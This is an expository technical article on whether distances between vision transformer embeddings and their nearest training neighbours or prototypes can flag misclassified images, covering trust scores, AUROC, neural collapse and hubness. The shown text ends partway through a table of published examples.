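# Whether distances in a vision transformer's embedding space separate correct from incorrect predictions

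## Embeddings, nearest neighbours and the measurement of separation

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them with attention layers, which pass information between the patches. It produces an embedding of the whole image, which is a single vector of several hundred numbers or more. Photographs of similar things tend to get similar embeddings. People who want to know why a ViT made a prediction therefore often look up the image's nearest neighbours, the training images whose embeddings are closest to its own, and present them as support for the prediction.

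Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky" and its five nearest neighbours in the training set are photographs of dogs. If such neighbours lie farther away when the label is wrong, a large distance could serve as a warning, and a program could pass the distant cases to a person. If not, the neighbours will look as convincing beside a mistake as beside a correct answer.

### From photograph to prediction

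*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the network divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, each a list of 768 numbers (256 pixels times three colours). A learned linear map turns each list into a vector of length D. The network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. Each layer then mixes information between positions by attention and applies a small two-layer network to each position separately. The class token does not represent any one patch, so it can collect information about the whole image. Its state after the last layer, rescaled by a normalisation step, is the embedding. D is 768, 1,024 or 1,280 in the paper's Base, Large and Huge models respectively, and "ViT-L/16"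 means the Large model with 16-pixel patches.

*A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) gives results for two embeddings of each image, the class token alone and the class token joined to an average over the image. Both come from the same network, but an image's nearest neighbours can differ between them.

A classification layer turns the embedding x into probabilities. For each class k it holds a weight vector wₖ and an offset bₖ, and computes a score zₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ. The softmax function then makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one:

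pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a model gives three classes scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model predicts the first class, with a softmax confidence of 0.84. This confidence often differs from the chance that the prediction is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a convolutional network, an older alternative to the ViT, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its confidence averaged 80% on the images it got wrong. Wrong predictions still tended to have lower confidence than correct ones, so confidence is useful for ranking predictions.

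Most ViTs in use were pretrained on one large collection of images and then adapted to another task. The two ways of doing this give different embeddings. In fine-tuning, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the output layer with one that has a row of weights for each new class, then train the whole network further, which changes the embeddings. With frozen embeddings, the pretrained network stays as it is and only the new output part is trained. For example, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) keeps the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3-7B fixed, takes 4,096 numbers per X-ray from it, and trains a head of about 2.1 million parameters on them. That head reduces the 4,096 numbers to 512 before its final layer, so even here "the embedding" could mean either vector, and anyone making a claim about neighbours has to specify which.

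### Having neighbours and deciding by them

Nearest neighbours can be found for any classifier that produces embeddings, but an ordinary ViT does not use them to make predictions. Its classification layer multiplies the embedding by its weights, and any search for neighbours happens afterwards.

Other classifiers do decide this way. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, took a frozen ViT-L/14 called DINOv2 and stored its embeddings of the ImageNet training set, 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Copying the label of the single nearest stored image gave the right answer for 81.1% of the validation images. A weighted vote among several neighbours reached 83.6%, and a linear classification layer on embeddings from the same model 86.3%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of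 VLMs*, used a plain majority vote on embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model pretrained on images and text together. One neighbour gave 83.70% and nine gave 86.61%, and across the models they tried the best number lay between seven and eleven. (Prototype classifiers work on the same principle, with a training image or an average of several as the reference point.)

When a classifier copies its nearest neighbour's label, every mistake can be traced to a nearest training image whose label is wrong for the input. With a separate classification layer, the prediction can be wrong even when all the neighbours have the right label, or right when they all have the wrong one.

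The gap between nearest-neighbour and linear-layer accuracy depends on the pretraining. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, trained ViT-L/16 networks on ImageNet by two methods that use no labels, froze them, and classified images from the embeddings using either nearest neighbours or a linear layer. With the DINOv3 method, neighbours gave 82.2% accuracy and a linear layer 83.4%. With a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches, neighbours gave 31.4% and a linear layer 60.3%. The linear layer was therefore right where the neighbours' vote was wrong for at least 28.9% of images. The masked autoencoder's embeddings contained the information needed to classify these images, but distance gives every dimension the same weight, while a linear layer can learn to ignore irrelevant ones. Judging that network's predictions by their neighbours would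 therefore mean rejecting many correct ones.

### Two distances, three measures

The Euclidean distance between embeddings a and b is the ordinary straight-line one:

d(a, b) = √ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It depends only on the vectors' directions, and is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Geirhos and colleagues use it and describe it as the default for models like DINOv2.

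The two can disagree. From the point (1, 0), the point (1, 1) is nearer than (3, 0) by Euclidean distance, 1 against 2. By cosine distance (3, 0) is nearer, since it lies in exactly the same direction. The disagreement goes away once every vector has length one, because then

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2a·b = 2 × (cosine distance).

For embeddings scaled to unit length, cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order. Their values differ, so a threshold chosen for one cannot be applied directly to the other. For example, a cosine distance of 0.08 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.40.

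Now suppose that the husky photograph has these five nearest neighbours, with all vectors scaled to length one. The values are invented.

| Neighbour | Label | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | husky | 0.40 |
| 2 | malamute | 0.50 |
| 3 | husky | 0.52 |
| 4 | husky | 0.55 |
| 5 | wolf | 0.60 |

Absolute distance is the distance to the nearest neighbour of any class, in this example 0.40. Relative distance is the distance to the nearest example of a class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. For the prediction "husky" it is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, and a value above 1 means the predicted class is closer. Cosine distances would give 0.125 / 0.08 = 1.56, the square of 1.25. Neighbour agreement is the share of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, which is three out of five here.

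Suppose a second classification layer, on the same frozen embeddings, outputs "malamute" for this photograph. Absolute distance is still 0.40, because it doesn't depend on the prediction. Relative distance falls to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 and agreement to one in five. At most one of the two predictions is right, but absolute distance is the same for both, so it can't distinguish between them. It can at most indicate that an image is of a kind the classifier often gets wrong.

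*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced relative distance under the name "trust score". The method first discards the most isolated training examples of each class, and it works with any representation of the data, from raw inputs to a network's inner layers. A low score indicates that a prediction is unreasonable given the training data. Where classes overlap, however, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and the paper does not guarantee that the score will identify them. If a classifier copies the label of the single nearest stored image, relative distance computed over the same images is always at least 1, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

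A problem with agreement is that it depends on how finely the classes are divided. Geirhos and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph whose five nearest neighbours all look sensible but carry four different labels, so at most two of the five can agree with any prediction.

### Scoring ten predictions

Testing any of these measures requires a list of predictions, a score for each, and a record of which were wrong. A prediction counts as wrong here if it differs from the dataset's label. It may still be right about the picture, because labels can be faulty, and Volkov and colleagues cite an estimate that around 20% of ImageNet's labels have some problem.

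The table lists ten invented predictions, sorted by absolute distance. The last two columns show the result of accepting every prediction down to a given row and rejecting the rest.

| Distance | Prediction | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 0.25 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 0.30 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 0.35 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
| 0.40 | right | 50% | 80% |
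| 0.45 | right | 60% | 83% |
| 0.50 | right | 70% | 86% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 78% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 100% | 70% |

Coverage is the share of predictions that remain after rejection. Rejecting the three most distant images raises accuracy from 70% to 86%. Rejecting five lowers it to 80%, because two more correct predictions are removed while the wrong prediction at distance 0.35 remains. That prediction is a close error, meaning its nearest neighbour is as near as those of typical correct predictions, whose distances average 0.39 here. Removing it by distance alone requires rejecting seven of the ten predictions.

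AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the whole ranking in one number. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as a probability, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a larger distance than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right predictions make 21 pairs. The wrong prediction at 0.35 is farther than three of the right ones, the one at 0.55 is farther than six, and the one at 0.70 is farther than all seven. The wrong prediction is therefore farther in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

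Ties count as half, as defined in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020). This rule hardly matters for distances but matters a good deal for neighbour agreement, which can take only six values with five neighbours.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) scored the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by the Euclidean distance, after rescaling each dimension, between each image's embedding and the average embedding of its predicted class. The AUROC was 0.82. The embeddings came from the classifier itself, a ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network rather than a ViT.

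The score with the best AUROC may not have the best accuracy at a given coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes this point about methods tuned for one or the other. If the wrong predictions among the ten are instead ranked third, ninth and tenth, AUROC is still 16/21, but accuracy falls from 100% to 67% at 30% coverage and rises from 75% to 88% at 80% coverage. The first ordering is therefore better for someone who can accept only the safest third of predictions, while the second suits someone who must answer most of the time.

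An AUROC is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy, especially when comparing classifiers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a change which makes a classifier less accurate can raise its AUROC if the new mistakes are easy to detect.

### Different averages, overlapping groups

Of the ten predictions, the wrong ones lie farther away on average than the correct ones, at 0.53 against 0.39. This difference in averages is much weaker evidence of separation than it seems, although it is what people usually mean when they say that distance separates errors from correct predictions.

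In a hypothetical set of 1,000 predictions, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. Distances are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0.50 for correct predictions, a mean of 0.55 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 0.10 for both. The difference in means is almost five times its standard error, so it is statistically significant. But a rule that flags every prediction with a distance above 0.60 catches about 31 of the 100 errors and misses the other 69. It also flags about 143 correct predictions, so more than four in five flagged predictions are correct. The AUROC is 0.64.

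A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and no threshold fully separates the two groups, because their distances overlap. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the two groups' score distributions completely determine the AUROC, which rises as they overlap less. The number of errors does not affect the AUROC. If only 10 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong and the two distributions stayed the same, it would still be 0.64, but the rule would flag about 157 correct predictions to catch three errors. The overlap depends on what causes the errors, such as classes that look alike or wrong labels in the training set.

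### Errors and outliers

Hendrycks and Gimpel treat error detection and out-of-distribution detection as related but separate problems. Error detection means telling wrong predictions from right ones. Out-of-distribution detection means telling images unlike the training data from images that resemble it, regardless of whether the classifier was right.

Out-of-distribution detection and error detection can require opposite decisions about the same image. Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a husky on a lawn "malamute". The training set holds hundreds of similar photographs, so the image's nearest neighbours are close. An out-of-distribution detector should accept the image, but an error detector should flag it. Now suppose the classifier correctly labels an embroidered zebra on a cushion "zebra". Nothing in the training set resembles this image, so its neighbours are far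 away. The out-of-distribution detector should flag it, and the error detector should accept it. A score that is large whenever an image is unfamiliar would therefore handle both images correctly for out-of-distribution detection but get both wrong for error detection.

Jaeger and colleagues object that much research on out-of-distribution detection is presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures but tests whether a score finds images that somebody has labelled as outliers. People can disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier for a classifier of apes and bears, but they can check whether the classifier called it an ape.

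The two problems do coincide for images of new classes, because a classifier that has no correct label to give can only be wrong. *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (2025) describes a system that uses distances between ViT embeddings to recognise individual animals. If the nearest stored image is farther away than a fixed Euclidean threshold, the system reports a new individual; otherwise it returns the most common identity among the few nearest images. Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs from 64 classes outside ImageNet lay farther from their nearest ImageNet neighbours, by cosine distance in frozen DINOv2 embeddings, than ImageNet's own validation images did. This is good evidence that distance is sensitive to novelty, but it doesn't show whether distance can reveal errors among known classes, such as a husky classified as a malamute.

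In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction when deciding whether to accept a prediction, using two scores with a threshold for each. The first score tests whether the image resembles the training data, and the second tests whether the predicted label can be trusted. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both tests. The husky on the lawn easily passes the first, so only the second can lead the system to reject the prediction.

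## Theory: when an error should lie far from the training data

The distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour depends on how many training images lie in that part of the embedding space. Whether the prediction is right also depends on how the classes mix there, and a classifier can go wrong in a crowded region as easily as in an empty one. So there is no general reason for errors to lie far from the training data, and whether a particular error should depends on what caused it.

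### Distance as a measure of density

A standard formula, which Jiang and colleagues use in their proofs, connects distance to density. Let r be the distance from a point x to its k-th nearest neighbour among n training points in D dimensions. The density f at x, meaning the share of the data per unit of volume, is then approximately

f(x) ≈ k / (n · v · rᴰ)

where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The reasoning is simple: a ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour has volume v·rᴰ and holds k of the n points. On a line, the "ball" is an interval of length 2r. Setting k = 1 and solving for r gives

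r ≈ 1 / (2nf)

so twice the density means half the distance. If the training points fall independently of one another, this is also the average distance to the nearest one.

Neither formula contains a class label, so absolute distance measures how much training data lies near an image. It can reveal only errors related to a lack of such data.

Some errors lie far from the training data because it contains few similar images. If the training set has almost no huskies seen from above, a classifier must classify such a photograph based on rather different ones, and the nearest neighbours will be far away. Adding photographs from above would bring the nearest neighbours closer and probably correct the prediction too.

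Errors caused by class overlap can lie close to the training data. Some huskies look just like malamutes, and a classifier gets some of these dogs wrong no matter how close the nearest training images are. Collecting ten times as many photographs would bring those neighbours closer without making the two breeds easier to tell apart.

Wrong labels also produce errors close to the training data. Suppose a training photograph of a husky is labelled "malamute" and the classifier has memorised it. The classifier will call similar huskies malamutes, and their embeddings will lie close to the mislabelled one. If the wrong label is in the test set instead, a correct prediction is recorded as an error, at a distance typical of correct predictions. Such false errors lower the measured AUROC. If distance detects genuine errors with an AUROC of 0.80, but a third of the recorded errors come from faulty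 test labels, the measured AUROC will be about ⅔ × 0.80 + ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.70.

### Two classes on a line

Overlap between classes can cause errors that more training data won't remove. In a simple example, a one-dimensional embedding has two classes, A and B, with 500 training points each. Both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, and their centres are at 0 and 2. The best possible rule, which predicts A to the left of 1 and B to the right, gets 15.9% of test images wrong.

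The boundary at 1 is the densest point on the line, because the densities of the two classes add up there. The average distances follow from the formula above. At −1, for instance, the classes contribute 500 × 0.242 and 500 × 0.0044 training points per unit of length, or 123 in total, so the average distance is 1 / (2 × 123) = 0.0041. The table also includes a second version of the example, with the centres at 0 and 6 and the boundary at 3.

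| Centres | Position of a class-A image | Prediction | Average distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | −1 | A (right) | 0.0041 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | on the boundary | 0.0021 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | B (wrong) | 0.0022 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | A (right) | 0.0025 |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | on the boundary | 0.113 |

With centres at 0 and 2, the class-A image at 2 is mislabelled, yet its nearest neighbour is on average about half as far away as that of the correctly labelled image at −1. The same pattern holds across the whole population, because most errors lie a short way past the boundary, where data are plentiful, while many correct predictions are for images on the flanks, where data are sparse. Using the distance to the single nearest neighbour to detect errors gives an AUROC of about 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Better density estimates lower the AUROC further, and flagging the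 points with the lowest exact density would give about 0.20. The single-neighbour AUROC is closer to 0.5 only because that distance is such a noisy estimate of density.

With centres at 0 and 6, there are almost no images near the boundary, and the distance there is about 45 times the distance at a centre. The AUROC is now about 0.94, but most of the distant images are still classified correctly. Only one class-A image in 740 falls beyond 3 and gets the wrong label. Just as many fall beyond −3, on the side away from class B, and all of these are labelled correctly. The average distance at −3 is 0.23, twice that at the boundary.

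In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) studied a 20-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 64-dimensional embeddings. For each test image, he measured the distance to the nearest decision boundary and to the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training embeddings. The hull was closer than the boundary for 78.3% of test images. One exception was an image of a bird behind parallel wires, which was 0.37 from the boundary and 2.14 from the hull. After he erased the wires, the image was 1.2 from the boundary and 0.6 from the hull.

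He describes ambiguous images in general as close to the boundary and far from the training data, which would match the version with the gap. But he selected them by subtracting one distance from the other, so the most extreme cases were bound to have both properties. He also didn't compare wrong predictions with right ones, and distance to the hull isn't the same as distance to the nearest neighbour. This is suggestive evidence for one small convolutional network but doesn't settle the question for ViTs.

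### What relative distance adds

Relative distance, unlike absolute distance, uses the labels. In the example with centres at 0 and 2, a point on the boundary is on average equally far from the nearest point of each class (0.0041), so the ratio is about 1. This ratio is a useful warning that absolute distance does not provide.

For an image at 2, the nearest class-B point is on average 0.0025 away and the nearest class-A point 0.0185. The relative distance for the prediction B is therefore about 7.4, which strongly supports the prediction even if the image belongs to class A and the prediction is wrong. About 14% of all class-A errors lie at or beyond 2, where the ratio is at least this large.

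No score computed from the embedding and the prediction can distinguish a class-B image at 2 from a class-A image at 2, because the two have the same embedding and therefore the same prediction. Neighbour agreement has the same limit. Around 2, about 88% of both training points and test images belong to class B. High agreement correctly indicates that most predictions there are right, but the remaining 12% of test images are misclassified even though most of their neighbours belong to the predicted class.

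Relative distance works best on mistakes that a better classifier would have avoided. Suppose a badly trained classifier puts its boundary at 0.5 instead of 1. It labels an image at 0.75 as B, although class A is more common there. The nearest A is on average 0.0033 away and the nearest B is 0.0055 away, so the relative distance is 0.6 and the score flags the prediction.

### The Trust Score and its guarantee

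Jiang and colleagues turn this into a theorem with their trust score. They first find a "high-density set" for each class by computing each training point's distance to the tenth-nearest point of the same class and dropping the fraction α of points with the largest distances. The trust score is the relative distance computed from these sets. Without this step, a single husky among the malamutes could make "husky" look well supported there.

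The guarantee compares a prediction with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule that always picks the most probable class for a given input. If the score is far enough below 1, the prediction very probably differs from the Bayes-optimal one. If it is far enough above 1, the two very probably agree. In between, the theorem is silent. It needs a large enough training sample and these assumptions:

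- Each class's data lie on or near a smooth surface, possibly of much lower dimension than the space around it, with some noise allowed.
- The density changes neither too abruptly nor too gradually at the edge of each high-density set.
- If an image is closer to one class's set than to another's by more than a set margin, the closer class really is the more probable one.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which is roughly that distance is informative about class. This is plausible for a good embedding but very unlikely to hold for raw pixels, and the method does not check it.

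In the worked example, the guarantee catches none of the errors even under ideal conditions, because every wrong prediction is also the Bayes-optimal one. With α at 5%, the high-density sets run from −1.96 to 1.96 for class A and from 0.04 to 3.96 for class B. An image between 0.04 and 1.96 lies inside both sets, so given unlimited data its distance to each is zero and the theorem's conditions can't be met. About 84% of class-A errors fall in this range. The other 16% lie farther right, where the score is high and the theorem correctly implies that the prediction agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, although both are wrong about the image.

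The paper's results on images were weak. On small tabular datasets the trust score beat the classifier's confidence, though on one set of handwritten digits its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate with training. For larger image datasets the paper used convolutional networks with test accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.5% on SVHN (house numbers), 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. It computed distances from the class scores, from the layer before them, and from that layer reduced to 20 dimensions. It concluded that the trust score might give little or no improvement over confidence, and called CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". The tests on these larger datasets also skipped the high-density step, so they tested only plain relative distance. The experiments date from 2018 and involve no ViT, so they can't show how the score behaves on modern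 pretrained embeddings.

### When fine-tuning pulls classes into tight clusters

So far the embedding has stayed fixed. Fine-tuning changes it, and can turn overlapping classes into what look like cleanly separated ones.

The extreme case is neural collapse, a pattern that can appear when training continues long after the network gets every training image right. Kim and Yoon (2026) list its four parts in *MahaVar*. Each class's training embeddings converge on their average. The class averages spread out until they are all equally far from one another. The classifier's weight vectors line up with these averages. The classification layer ends up picking the class with the nearest average. At that point a ViT's linear layer would in effect be a prototype classifier.

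To see what this does to errors, take the overlapping classes again and suppose that fine-tuning moves a test image at position x to

3 + 3 · tanh(2(x − 1))

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Images well to the left of 1 end up near 0, images well to the right end up near 6, and only those close to 1 stay in the gap. Suppose also that the network has fitted its training set, so that every training image of class A now lies near 0 and every one of class B near 6. The boundary moves to 3, but all the predictions stay the same, and 15.9% are still wrong.

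After fine-tuning, the AUROC of the distance to the nearest cluster centre is 0.80, whereas exact density gave 0.20 before. Errors tend to lie closer to the boundary than correct predictions do, and fine-tuning has changed the boundary from the most crowded place on the line to the emptiest. Distance now measures how far an image is from the boundary, which is roughly what softmax confidence measures too.

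But the class-A image that started at 2 is now at 5.89, which is 0.11 from the centre of class B. A correctly classified class-A image that started at 0 is also 0.11 from its own centre. The error lies inside the wrong cluster, so neither absolute nor relative distance separates it from a correct prediction. This kind of fine-tuning makes borderline errors easier to detect by distance, but it makes other errors look like correct predictions.

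Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish two kinds of collapse for test images. Under "strong" collapse, every test image would land on the average of its most probable class. Under "weak" collapse, it would land on some class's point, possibly the wrong one. Weak collapse would make absolute distance useless for detecting errors, since correct and incorrect predictions would all have a distance of zero. They trained convolutional networks of several designs on five image datasets until the training loss was almost zero. Training embeddings collapsed in many cases, although some spread remained on CIFAR-10 and a few others. Test embeddings did not collapse in any case. They kept some spread around the clusters, so distance could still carry information.

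Ordinary training may not even reach collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50, another convolutional network, through training on two image datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of steps.

For ViTs there are direct measurements on training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, used a quantity known as NC1, which compares the spread within classes to the spread between class averages:

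NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of embeddings around their own class average, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse where none exists). Smaller values mean tighter clusters relative to the gaps between them. In the example on a line, the formula gives 0.5 when the centres are at 0 and 2, and 0.06 when they are at 0 and 6. The table shows the values for the last-layer embeddings of a ViT-B/32 and a ResNet-50, first frozen and then fully fine-tuned.

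| Dataset | ViT-B/32, frozen | ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, frozen | ResNet-50, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.90 | 3.33 | 19.84 | 0.25 |
| Textures | 1.99 | 0.97 | 3.54 | 0.25 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.66 | 0.14 | 1.49 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning tightened the ViT's clusters on all three datasets, by factors of 2.1 to 5.4. The ResNet's clusters tightened far more on aircraft and textures, so findings about collapse in convolutional networks may not fully apply to ViTs. These measurements cover only training images, so they don't show whether the ViT's test errors fell between clusters or inside the wrong ones, which matters most for error detection.

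A perfectly symmetric arrangement of C class averages also needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Kim and Yoon point out that ViT-B has 768 dimensions and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this arrangement can't form, and some pairs of classes have to be closer together than others. These pairs presumably include look-alike classes such as husky and malamute.

Kim and Yoon prove that, near collapse, an image from a known class is close to one class average and far from all the others, while many outliers lack this pattern. Their proof assumes that every image from a known class lies within a fixed radius of its own class average, and that this radius is less than half the distance between averages. The nearest average is then always the correct one, so a classifier that picks it makes no errors. This kind of theory can justify using distance to detect out-of-distribution images, but it can't explain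 errors among known classes because its assumptions rule them out.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured collapse in convolutional networks and fine-tuned ViTs. They found that scores based on prototypes and decision boundaries performed better as collapse increased, but that simple scores computed from the class probabilities were best at detecting misclassifications on both architectures.

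A related problem is feature collapse, where a network gives nearly the same embedding to images that look quite different, because the difference didn't matter for the labels it trained on. Hui and colleagues illustrate it with CIFAR-10's ten classes merged into two groups of five. If a network's embeddings collapsed completely onto two points, one per group, they would no longer distinguish the classes within a group, and a classifier using them could reach at most 20% accuracy on the original ten classes. A test image's neighbours can then be very close to it in embedding space and share almost nothing with it except the group label. Frozen embeddings from general pretraining are less prone to this because they weren't trained to keep only the information needed to predict the task's labels.

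### Many dimensions: squeezed distances and hubs

Solving the density formula for r shows that distance depends on density only through a D-th root, so a given difference in density changes distance less as the number of dimensions grows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If one region has half the density of another, its neighbours are twice as far away on a line, 7% farther in 10 dimensions and 0.09% farther in 768. Relative distance shrinks in the same way. A density ratio of 7.4 between two classes gives a distance ratio of 7.4 on a line but only 1.22 in 10 dimensions.

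This is one form of distance concentration, the tendency of distances in many dimensions to become nearly equal. For example, the distance between two random points from a standard normal distribution averages 1.8 in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and 39.2 in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

Concentration harms error detection less than you might expect from these numbers, because AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, and squeezing them together doesn't change their order. The problem is that the nearest neighbour may be far away. In enough dimensions, a typical point in a normally distributed cloud is farther from its nearest neighbour than from the cloud's centre. The ball in the density formula then reaches past the centre, even though it holds only k points, so r no longer describes the density near the test image.

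Unlike random normal points, embeddings of photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have dimensions. This smaller number is called the intrinsic dimension. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in estimating their high-density sets depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than on the number of dimensions in the vector. This is the main theoretical reason to expect distances between 768-dimensional vectors to be useful at all.

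High intrinsic dimension also produces hubs: training images that turn up among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. Their counterparts, antihubs, are nobody's neighbour. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain hubs using normally distributed points. In many dimensions, two random vectors x and y are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

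The nearest x to any given y is then the one with the smallest length, so the same few central points, called hubs, are nearest to almost every y. The underlying cause is uneven density, because a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser. High dimension alone isn't enough, since points spread evenly over a sphere produce no hubs even in 32 dimensions.

Salvy and colleagues measured this effect in frozen ViT embeddings by counting how often each image appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% of images would appear a little over twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear.

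| Embedding | Dataset | Appearances of the top 1%, relative to the average | Images that never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (1,024 numbers) | ImageNet | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv2 (1,024 numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 6.5 times | 14% |
| DINOv3 (4,096 numbers) | ImageNet | 8.0 times | 20% |
| DINOv3 (4,096 numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 9.0 times | 24% |

Cosine distance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Scaling every vector to length one lowered the first measure from 8.8 to 6.0 and the second from 20% to 12%, averaged over all the encoders and datasets tested.

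Hubs are unreliable neighbours for judging predictions. If one malamute photograph is a hub, it will appear close to many photographs of other breeds, so its closeness is weak evidence about any one of them. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper on software for measuring and reducing hubs, points out that hubs can spread their class labels too widely. That would affect neighbour agreement and relative distance most directly. None of these studies compared hubs around correct and incorrect predictions, so the size of the effect on error detection is unknown.

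A common correction for hubs divides the distance between two images by the square root of μ₁μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are each image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. Two images then count as close only if they are close relative to both of these averages. Salvy and colleagues repeat this step until every image has the same average neighbour distance, which nearly eliminates antihubs. Earlier work they cite found that such scaling methods consistently make nearest-neighbour classification more accurate, so the correction should make the neighbours' labels more trustworthy. But equalising the average distances also erases the differences in density among the training images, which absolute distance relies on.

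## Published examples with their distances

In theory, an error can lie either far from the training data or close to it, so it helps to look at distances in real embeddings. In *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023) reported these distances for a handful of test images and a frozen ViT. They concluded that wrongly classified images tend to lie farther from their closest prototypes than correctly classified ones. A revised version, named *IDEAL* after their method, appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2025.

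### A classifier that copies its nearest prototype

In these examples, IDEAL takes its embeddings from a frozen ViT-B/16 pretrained on billions of images with a method called SWAG. It groups each class's training embeddings with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point belongs to the cluster with the nearest average. Each cluster supplies one prototype, which can be the cluster's average or the real training image nearest to it. There are usually a tenth as many prototypes as training images. The published examples use real images, which a person can look at.

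IDEAL gives a test image the label of its closest prototype by Euclidean distance. The prototypes are one tenth of the training images, and IDEAL does not use the rest at this stage. The nearest prototype is therefore never closer than the nearest training image, and is often farther away.

This rule also means that the nearest prototype always belongs to the predicted class. If the prototype closest to a deer is a horse, IDEAL predicts "horse" and shows that horse as the first supporting picture. That match would occur for every test image, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it is not evidence that the prediction is correct. Signs of an error can come only from the distance, the prototype's appearance, or the prototypes ranked below it.

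Lower-ranked prototypes also carry information. On CIFAR-10, Angelov and colleagues compared copying the label of the nearest prototype, a real image, with taking a vote among several. Accuracy was 94.04% with one prototype and 95.34% with nine, a net gain of about 130 of the 10,000 test images. The nine-prototype vote therefore corrected more than a fifth of the roughly 600 errors made with only the nearest prototype.

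### Three correct predictions and three errors

The main examples are pairs of predictions, one correct and one incorrect, from three datasets. Oxford Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog, STL-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and Caltech-101 has 101 kinds of object. The table gives the three nearest prototypes for each test image, with their distances.

| Dataset | True class | Prediction | Nearest | Second | Third |
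|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | Abyssinian | Abyssinian (right) | Abyssinian, 26.093 | Abyssinian, 27.167 | Egyptian Mau, 27.662 |
| Oxford Pets | Abyssinian | Bengal (wrong) | Bengal, 34.244 | Maine Coon, 35.445 | Bengal, 35.991 |
| STL-10 | horse | horse (right) | horse, 27.845 | horse, 28.249 | horse, 29.528 |
| STL-10 | deer | horse (wrong) | horse, 36.994 | horse, 42.666 | dog, 43.536 |
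| Caltech-101 | camera | camera (right) | camera, 22.492 | camera, 27.346 | camera, 40.898 |
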